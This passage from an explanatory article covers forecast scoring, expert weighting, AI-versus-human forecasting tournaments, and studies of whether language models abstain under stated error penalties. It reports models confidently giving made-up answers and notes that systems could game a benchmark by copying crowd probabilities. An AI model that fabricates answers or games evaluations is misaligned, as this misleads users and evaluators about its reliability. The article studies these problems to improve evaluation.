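For Emil, the calibration statistic is 20 × (0.2 ln 4 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) = 3.56, and a calibrated expert would get a value at least that high about 31% of the time. His information score is 0.1 ln(0.05/0.35) + 0.9 ln(0.45/0.15) = 0.79. He gets more weight than Dora because his intervals are more than three times as informative and ten questions are too few to show that he is overconfident. Farid's intervals are the narrowest, but they missed six of the ten true values. Even without the cut-off, he would get less than 1% of the weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores.

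The calibration score depends on the number of questions as well as on the expert. If Emil kept the same proportions over 30 questions, his score would drop to 0.014 and his weight would fall to zero. Cooke showed that, with the best choice of cut-off, experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating their true beliefs. Over just ten questions, this long-run result gives weaker protection against strategic answers than a strictly proper score gives on a single question.

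Farid's score would not be unusual for a real expert. In 33 professionally commissioned studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert above 0.05. These experts are hard to identify without testing them. In the few studies that asked experts to rate each other, the ratings correlated negatively with measured performance, and weighting experts by how often others cited their work did about as well as weighting them equally.

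### Does weighting by performance help?

Performance weights gave the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, equal weights in 3, and a simple average of the experts' quantiles in 4. But these comparisons used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that this favours performance weighting and that its advantage might not carry over to new questions.

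An analyst can check the panel by setting the experts' weights on some of the seed questions and testing the panel on the rest. Leaving out one question at a time biases this test, because an expert who did badly on the omitted question gets more weight when the panel is tested on it. Setting the weights on only a few questions is also a problem, because that is too few to distinguish good experts from bad ones.

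Colson and Cooke's 2017 cross-validation used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and averaged the results over every possible choice of that 80%. On the held-out questions, performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting, but its calibration was worse than on the questions used to set the weights.

This answers part of Clemen's objection. But with ten seed questions, only two remain for each test. A panel whose 90% interval misses one of those two values still gets a calibration score of 0.19, so the combined score on such small tests depends heavily on the information score, where performance weighting has an advantage. The evidence more strongly supports the claim that performance weights produce narrower intervals with an acceptable loss of calibration than the claim that they improve calibration.

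Seed questions have to come from the experts' own field, and an analyst needs to know the subject well to write good ones. In an early study, experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance in their field. Experienced and inexperienced experts did about equally well outside it, but the experienced ones did much better within it. Even seed questions from the field may differ from the target questions in ways that matter. A volcanologist who is good at estimating last year's gas emissions may be bad at estimating the chance of a collapse in the next 50 years, and the analyst usually can't find out, because the target questions rarely resolve in time.

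### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking only questions that will resolve soon. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran one from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Most questions resolved between a month and a year later. The organisers chose questions on which a reasonable probability would lie between 10% and 90%, and scored the forecasts on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2.

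The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers online and randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. A tutorial of about an hour on probability and common biases improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Teams were about 23% more accurate than people working alone. The project also put each year's top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams together.

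Training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters all improved both calibration and resolution in Murphy's sense. The gain in resolution matters more to users of the forecasts, because statistical correction could have fixed the calibration afterwards. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that, 300 days ahead, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

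The random assignment makes the results for training and teamwork fairly convincing. The superforecasters' results are harder to interpret because they were already good forecasters before they joined their elite teams, so their later success reflects both their skill and the effect of working together. The percentages apply to questions with real uncertainty, since an hour's training would have had little to improve on questions with obvious answers.

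### What to do about a missing forecast

Tournament questions stay open for weeks or months, and forecasters can revise their probabilities as news arrives. Few people forecast on every question every day, so the organiser has to decide how to score missing forecasts.

Suppose Ivo and Hana are forecasting a question that stays open for ten days and resolves yes. All the other forecasters say 0.6 for nine days and 0.9 on the last day. Ivo does the same. Hana waits until the last day and then says 0.9.

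| Treatment of days without a forecast | Hana | Ivo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore them (mean Brier score, lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.145 |
| Fill in 50% (mean Brier score) | 0.226 | 0.145 |
| Fill in the crowd median (mean Brier score) | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Count them as 0 (Metaculus baseline score, higher is better) | 8.5 | 32.2 |
| Count them as 0 (Metaculus peer score, higher is better) | 0 | 0 |

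Leaving out the days when a forecaster has no forecast rewards waiting, just as dropping skipped questions rewards selective answering. Filling in 50% for those days rewards early forecasting and gives everyone a reason to enter at least the base rate, but it may make an absent forecaster look worse informed than she is. Filling in the crowd median removes the penalty for absence, so a forecaster gains only by beating the crowd, but it also lets her get the crowd's score without doing any work.

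Metaculus's baseline score compares a forecast with complete ignorance. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. Metaculus averages the score over the life of the question and counts time without a forecast as 0. This weights the score by coverage, so Hana's 84.8 points on one day out of ten become 8.5. The baseline score rewards forecasting early and often, and also answering easy questions. Weighting by coverage only makes sense when higher scores are better, because multiplying a Brier penalty by coverage would reward people for not forecasting.

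A forecaster's peer score is 100 times the difference between their ln q and the average ln q of the other forecasters. A forecaster who says 0.6 when everyone else says 0.5 earns 100 × ln(0.6/0.5), or about 18 points, if the event happens. Like other relative scores, the peer score rewards forecasters for knowing something the others don't, and gives those who expect to do worse than the others a reason to leave the question blank.

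Scoring also needs a rule for the time between revisions, and the usual one is to carry the last forecast forward until the forecaster changes it. If someone forecasts 0.6 on the first day of the example and never revises it, her mean Brier score is 0.16, slightly worse than Ivo's. This rule rewards people for keeping their forecasts up to date, which can mean revising them even when there is no news, because the probability that something will happen by the end of June should usually fall as June passes without it.

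Whether a tournament sums or averages scores affects its published rankings. In its spring 2026 tournament for automated forecasters, Metaculus ranked entrants by the sum of their peer scores at a single moment on each question. One bot came 41st after forecasting on 51 of the 297 questions, and another came 21st with 137. Both would have placed in the top five by average score. Under this rule, a bot that was better than the rest on every question it answered could still rank below one that was slightly above average on all 297. Metaculus uses the sum to encourage bots to answer more questions and to limit the influence of lucky streaks.

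Coverage also makes comparisons with human entrants look more impressive than they are. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone, a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%. But according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than 75% of the questions, so it beat the other thousand or so partly because it forecast on more questions than they did.

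### Testing AI systems on old questions

A developer can test a language model's forecasting by asking it about future events and waiting for the outcomes. A backtest is faster: the developer asks about questions that have already resolved and tries to restrict the model to information from before the answers were known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways such backtests leak the answers.

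Testing a model only on questions that have already resolved can reveal some of the answers. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on such questions, including whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could not yet have resolved as "yes", and the model can deduce that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the date of the test.

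When developers write forecasting questions from later news articles, the wording can give away the answer, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. For example, a question about whether police would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street suggests that they did, since nobody would have thought to ask it in advance. On one set of yes-or-no questions written from news reports, even weak classifiers reached more than 80% accuracy by using such patterns.

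Search tools can also reveal later events, even when results are restricted to old pages. Pages change after their stated publication date, and search engines rank old pages using what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date acquired that meaning only in 2021. A model's training data may also include events after its stated cut-off. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 gave the date of a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents when the researchers' prompt said its cut-off was November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October.

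### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, avoids these leaks by using questions whose answers nobody knows when the systems submit their forecasts. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. The institute generates the other half automatically from databases, with questions such as whether a stock price or the number of armed clashes in a region will rise. A system must forecast on at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and any question it skips is scored as a forecast of 50%.

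Different systems answer different rounds of questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for question difficulty. It then converts the adjusted scores to an index. Epoch AI explains that 100% on this index is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. A group of 39 superforecasters supplied the human comparison in July 2024.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters outperformed every model. Their adjusted Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. By July 2026, the gap had mostly closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI first among AI systems, and reports that this system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks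 a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. On an early leaderboard that covers only the database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

The one-sided p-value for a difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41, and those for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore don't show a difference, though one may exist. The human forecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on the difficulty adjustment to connect different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this and has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

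Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, made the same criticism in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, it added that language models had not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, although it called this a small sample. The company has a commercial interest in the question because it sells superforecasts, but its point about comparing different questions is sound.

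Copying is a more serious problem for the questions taken from prediction platforms. Human and automated forecasters on ForecastBench could see the platform's probability from ten days before the deadline. Paleka and colleagues had warned that a system could do very well by looking up the crowd's forecast. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated what someone would score by submitting the number shown.

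| Forecaster | Index on platform questions, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the platform's probability | 51.5 |
| The same models, with it | 68.1 |
| Copying the probability shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute's own test models were barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the platform's probability, and worse than simply copying that probability when they were. Dominus tested 527 entries against the platforms' probabilities on the deadline date. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both were significantly better than the platforms if only those two are tested. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 resolved questions.

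In April 2026, Good Judgment could correctly report an index of 80.3 for the superforecasters on these questions. By August the index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and results hadn't changed. According to the analysis, it fell because it includes the average difficulty of all the platform's questions, which had risen. Anyone comparing the April and August scores could wrongly conclude that human forecasting had got worse.

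The mix of questions limits what readers can conclude from a high rank. About half of the 6,402 questions in an early version of ForecastBench's question bank came from one database of armed conflicts, according to a table by the benchmark's developers that Paleka and colleagues reprint. The questions generated from databases also followed only a few templates. Prediction platforms have their own biases, such as Polymarket's many questions about sports and cryptocurrency. Averaging Brier scores adds another bias. Suppose half the questions have a 50% base rate and half are about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only predict the base rate on the other questions scores 0.125. A second forecaster who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions but can only predict the base rate for the rare events scores about 0.10 and ranks higher,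 although a user who worries about rare disasters would prefer the first.

### Bots against people on Metaculus

Metaculus compares people and bots on the same questions at the same time, so it doesn't need to adjust their scores for difficulty. It pays a team of ten professional forecasters, hides their forecasts from the bots, and compares the team's combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. In spring 2026 it chose those bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection.

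The score is a peer score with only two participants. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A bot score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and a score of −1 means about 1% lower.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
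| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four tournaments but in neither of the two in 2026. Good Judgment's reply had cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", which doesn't describe the 2026 results. In the individual rankings for summer 2026, professionals took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

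On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the startups, calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. Metaculus's professional forecasters are a better comparison for judging AI systems against the best humans, and the two groups are nearly equal on questions that resolve within a few months.

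Near-equality on ordinary questions may not extend to other kinds. Policymakers often want conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won the next election. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

### Many questions, clear resolution and feedback

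Even these tournaments can barely distinguish good forecasters from slightly better ones. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' spring 2026 score ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. If the true difference were 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 830 questions for an interval that just excluded zero. Ten seed questions can identify someone like Farid, but they can't reliably rank Dora and Emil. More questions help less if their answers depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster in September 2024 could have treated one result of the US presidential election as certain and done very well or very badly on dozens of questions about 2025.

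Every track record also depends on questions that resolve clearly. Tournament organisers write the resolution rule before anyone forecasts, and Metaculus drops questions that it cannot resolve properly. Cooke's analysts look for seed questions with recorded answers. These track records therefore cover only events that somebody measures, and the recorded outcomes still contain some errors.

The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project learned within months how their forecasts had turned out, and could adjust. Developers of AI forecasters can get feedback much faster by retesting a system on the same past questions with past data after each change, provided that the system hasn't already seen the answers. People can't be retested this way because they remember what happened.

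Many institutions most need forecasts that look years ahead, but these get the least feedback. A forecaster at Mantic, an AI forecasting startup, thinks human judgement is still better than AI at these forecasts, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

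## Tests of language models that may decline to answer

Developers mostly test language models on questions with known answers, such as trivia and exam problems. A model can nearly always reply "I don't know", but few tests give it a reason to. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why models still make things up. In November 2025 they asked three popular models what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude a closed-end investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all of which were wrong. In their 2025 preprint, *Why language models hallucinate*, they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

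### Why guessing wins

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. According to Kalai and colleagues, this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. Their proof uses the model to classify statements, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. If the model is roughly calibrated, the share of false statements it generates is at least about twice the share that this method misclassifies in an equal mix of true statements and random errors.

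Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can't work it out from other people's. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that occur only once in a sample can be used to estimate how much of the population the sample has missed. Kalai and colleagues apply this to training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times in the text.

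These bounds apply to a model straight after the first stage of training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but scoring by accuracy alone discourages this, because the model can gain points by guessing but not by abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column of the table shows right answers minus wrong ones, which is the score with an error penalty of 1.

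| Model and instruction | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | −59.1 |

With no rule stated, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini overtakes it once the prompt makes clear that both models should guess. GPT-5-mini had also chosen fairly well when to abstain. With no rule stated, it was right on 43% of the questions it attempted. The extra guesses, on about 62% of all the questions, added only 5.8 points of accuracy, so roughly one in eleven of them was right.

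### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests in four leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025, to find out how common this incentive is. Nine gave virtually no credit for "I don't know". These included multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. SWE-bench gives a wrong patch the same score as an admission of uncertainty.

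The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Even there, a model may score lower for admitting it doesn't know than for giving a wrong answer. A reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or made-up content gets 5 or 6.

Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error for each model, but this doesn't measure how often the model makes things up. A model that made up a wrong answer to every question would have an error of zero, the best possible score, if it always stated 0% confidence. If it stated the same confidence but answered every question correctly, it would have the worst possible error.

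Researchers had already built separate tests that penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues think these have little effect as long as developers choose models by their results on the main leaderboards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post summarising the argument, says that adding a few such tests alongside the main ones is not enough. Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing questions and adding a stated scoring rule to each.

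### A consistency check, with and without a stated rule

If this diagnosis is right, a method that reduces made-up answers should score poorly under plain accuracy and well under a stated rule. Kalai and colleagues tested such a method in February 2026 on all the SimpleQA questions, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The first answer counted if they did, and otherwise the model abstained.

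Each cell below gives the score without the check and then with it. L is the error penalty, so the columns with L = 0 show plain accuracy.

| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
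| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns also show the error rates. Without the check, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong. With it, Gemini got 61% right and 9% wrong. The check therefore turned about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per hundred questions into abstentions. Since about a third of those answers were right, abstaining on them improves the score at any confidence threshold above about a third. Plain accuracy has a threshold of zero, so the check lowers it. Gemini made most of the remaining errors twice, and a check of this kind can't catch those.

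The check was worthwhile whenever errors were penalised, whether or not the model knew about the penalty. Stating the rule helped most clearly at L = 0, where the models were told never to abstain. For that case the researchers changed the check to have a model pick the better of its two answers, so the rise from 0.71 to 0.73 came from the second attempt, not from abstention. The experiment shows that a developer could adopt such a check without losing accuracy on a leaderboard, as long as the system can see the rule and switch between abstaining and guessing.

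The stated rule changed the models' behaviour even without the check. At L = 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. By default, Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the rule called for guessing.

At higher thresholds, the models abstained more but not nearly enough. Without the check, their scores ran from −0.31 to −0.05 at t = 0.75, where the penalty for an error was 3, and from −1.50 to −1.01 at t = 0.9, where it was 9. A model that declined every question would have scored 0. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored −1.50, must have answered at least 17% of all the questions wrongly, even though each error cancelled out nine right answers.

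Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. Overconfidence could explain it, since a model that is wrongly 95% sure of an answer should give it at t = 0.9. But a model might also estimate its chances of being right fairly well and fail to compare them with the threshold. The scores alone can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

### Three requirements for following a threshold

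Moon designed a study to distinguish between these explanations. To benefit from a stated threshold, a model must treat abstention as an available reply, apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and have a usable estimate of that probability. A prompt that mentions abstaining can satisfy the first requirement and raise the abstention rate even if the model does not use the threshold.

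Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of open models. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, making them far smaller than the four models that Kalai and colleagues used. The prompts stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' words, and half of them also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of 500 trivia questions that each model declined to answer, and it includes three larger models outside the main set.

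| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | With added line, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 36 | 37 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

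At a threshold of t = 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should raise it. Even with no scoring rule in the prompt, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

An abstention rate of 93% at t = 0.5 can't rise much further, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room to abstain more, and their rates changed by only about 3 percentage points. Other changes to the wording also affected abstention more than changing the threshold. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Inviting the model to say "I don't know", without giving a threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

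Without the added line, Moon's consistency check flagged 13.5% of questions on average, because the checkpoints declined them at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. For the final version of OLMo 3, it flagged 40%. For OLMo 2's checkpoints, it flagged less than 3%, mainly because they answered nearly every question at every threshold. These percentages aren't failure rates, since some reversals may be noise and the stated threshold might itself change a model's confidence.

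With the added line, reversals were rare. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at every threshold, and when forced to answer these it got only 32% right. Its steady refusals could reflect an estimated chance of success below 50% on almost every question. But it also declined many questions that it could have identified as worth answering.

To test whether the models could apply a threshold at all, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the rule, then asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. On Moon's measure of responsiveness, a model would score 1 if it followed the rule perfectly and 0 if it ignored the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on this test, and 0.18 when the prompt described the choice in the abstract without a real question.

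OLMo 3 relied heavily on the supplied probability, so this result suggests that it failed to apply the threshold. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the supplied probability, so their results are harder to interpret. Success on this task also does not guarantee compliance on ordinary questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its abstention on ordinary questions barely changed with t.

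### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can estimate its chance of being correct but doesn't use that estimate when deciding whether to answer, a separate program could make the decision. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether the answer was correct. The model's probability of replying "true" served as its confidence. The program recalibrated these probabilities against graded answers and released an answer only if its recalibrated confidence was above t.

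This guarantees that coverage never rises as the threshold increases, but the score may not improve. The scores below use the scale on which a model that always abstains gets 0.

| Threshold | Coverage, added line | Coverage, external threshold | Score, added line | Score, external threshold | Score with perfect selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
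| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At t = 0.5, the external threshold scored clearly better for all 12 checkpoints, probably because it answered more questions rather than because it chose them better. When Moon let the two methods answer equal numbers of questions, their accuracy did not clearly differ. At t = 0.75, the difference in score was too small to distinguish from chance.

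These figures are also close to a best case, because Moon recalibrated the confidence on questions from the same sets used for testing. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia, and tested on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the program answered too often. At t = 0.75 it scored 0.066 lower than it would have by always abstaining. With the sets swapped, it was too cautious, but it still beat the added line at t = 0.5. A developer who relies on an external threshold therefore needs graded answers to questions like those the model will be asked, and a way to notice when the questions change.

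### Teaching a small model to follow thresholds

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to follow the rule. The training examples covered 2,276 trivia questions, with a stated threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, and showed an answer only if the model's recalibrated confidence was above that threshold. A model that had learned the general rule would have answered most often at a threshold of 0.3, which was not used in training. The trained model answered 17% of questions at 0.3, compared with 31% at 0.5, 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and 0% at 0.9.

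The poor results may be partly due to the choice of training thresholds. Only about 3% of the examples at 0.9 contained an answer, so the model was trained on one moderate rule and one that amounted to "always abstain". A second version trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 did better, answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. Its decisions reversed on only 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first version. However, Moon trained it once and used 50% more examples, so it isn't clear whether the extra thresholds or the extra examples helped.

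In both versions, the models had learned to abstain after a particular form of words, and they abstained far less when the prompt changed slightly. At t = 0.75, the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised coverage from 1% to about 93% in the first version and to 93% in the second.

Training OLMo 3 to state its confidence also went badly. Two of the three trained copies stated 29% confidence for about 99% of their answers. The same methods worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where the model trained to abstain scored 0.088 at the unfamiliar threshold of 0.75 on the error-penalty scale, up from −0.054. That result comes from a single training run and 500 questions, but it suggests that the failures are specific to one model and training recipe.

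### What counts as an abstention

All these percentages depend on someone deciding which replies are abstentions. For example, a model asked when Tambora erupted might reply that Indonesia has had many large eruptions, which neither gives a year nor explicitly declines to answer.

Moon's main grader was a language model that judged whether a reply contained an attempt at an answer. A second method searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" or "abstain". Under the stated rule without the added line, the grader counted 12.7% of replies as abstentions declared in the first sentence and another 7.7% as undeclared abstentions. Nearly all the abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were undeclared, so the phrase search found almost none of them. For one reasoning model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the phrase search counted 1%.

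On 240 randomly chosen replies, the main grader agreed with Moon's final labels 97% of the time and the phrase search agreed 84% of the time. The main results hold under both methods, but comparisons between a model's decisions and its stated confidence depend on which method is used. Under the main grader, checkpoints were slightly more willing to answer when they had stated a confidence above t, but under the phrase search they were less willing.

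Technical problems can also make a model look cautious. An early checkpoint of SmolLM3 scored better than constant abstention at t = 0.75, which none of the 12 main checkpoints did. But 99% of its replies hit the length limit, and the grader counted many of the cut-off replies as abstentions.

### Model size, wording and method

The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as t rose, under the same wording, so size or general ability may explain part of the gap. Moon ran the final version of each small model on 200 questions from a cleaned version of SimpleQA, and none abstained detectably more at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75. But larger models don't reliably respond more to t. The abstention rates of Moon's two models with 32 billion parameters hardly changed, although one of them, OLMo 2 32B, was accurate enough to outscore constant abstention at t = 0.75.

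Evidence from other commercial models is mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskEval, a test whose prompts state a penalty of up to 100 for a wrong answer. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The questions came from a graduate-level science set, a school mathematics set and Humanity's Last Exam. As the penalty rose, the models' abstention rates and stated confidence barely changed. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

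The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using the stated confidence. These results are averages on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, with scores adjusted for the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score from own decisions | Score with threshold applied afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
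| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 0.84 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 0.76 | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty and fail to act on it. The table supports only the second part. Even at a penalty of 10, the threshold is 0.91, so a model that applied it would mostly abstain. Almost any rule that made these models answer less would have raised their scores, since all ten models in the study scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. Their calibration errors were around 0.5 or higher, so their stated confidence on these questions was a poor guide to whether they were right.

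RiskEval's results don't quite contradict those of Kalai and colleagues, because most of the models it tested were smaller or cheaper versions of their makers' products, and the questions and wording also differed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise found that leading models were "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt stated an error penalty. But *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models did refuse more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, though not in the pattern that would maximise their score. According to Moon's summary, the models chose better when the prompt posed the decision by itself, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Like Moon's experiment with supplied probabilities, this suggests that some models can reason about a bet but don't do so while answering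 a question.

Stating a cut-off instead of a penalty may help, since the model doesn't have to calculate the cut-off itself. Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour*, found that large models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but their abstentions were still far from what it required. At a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions, when it should have declined only those on which it had less than one chance in ten of being right. It was too cautious, whereas Kalai and colleagues found the opposite at high thresholds. By intervening on a model's internal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues also showed that this confidence can influence whether the model abstains, even if it applies the wrong cut-off.

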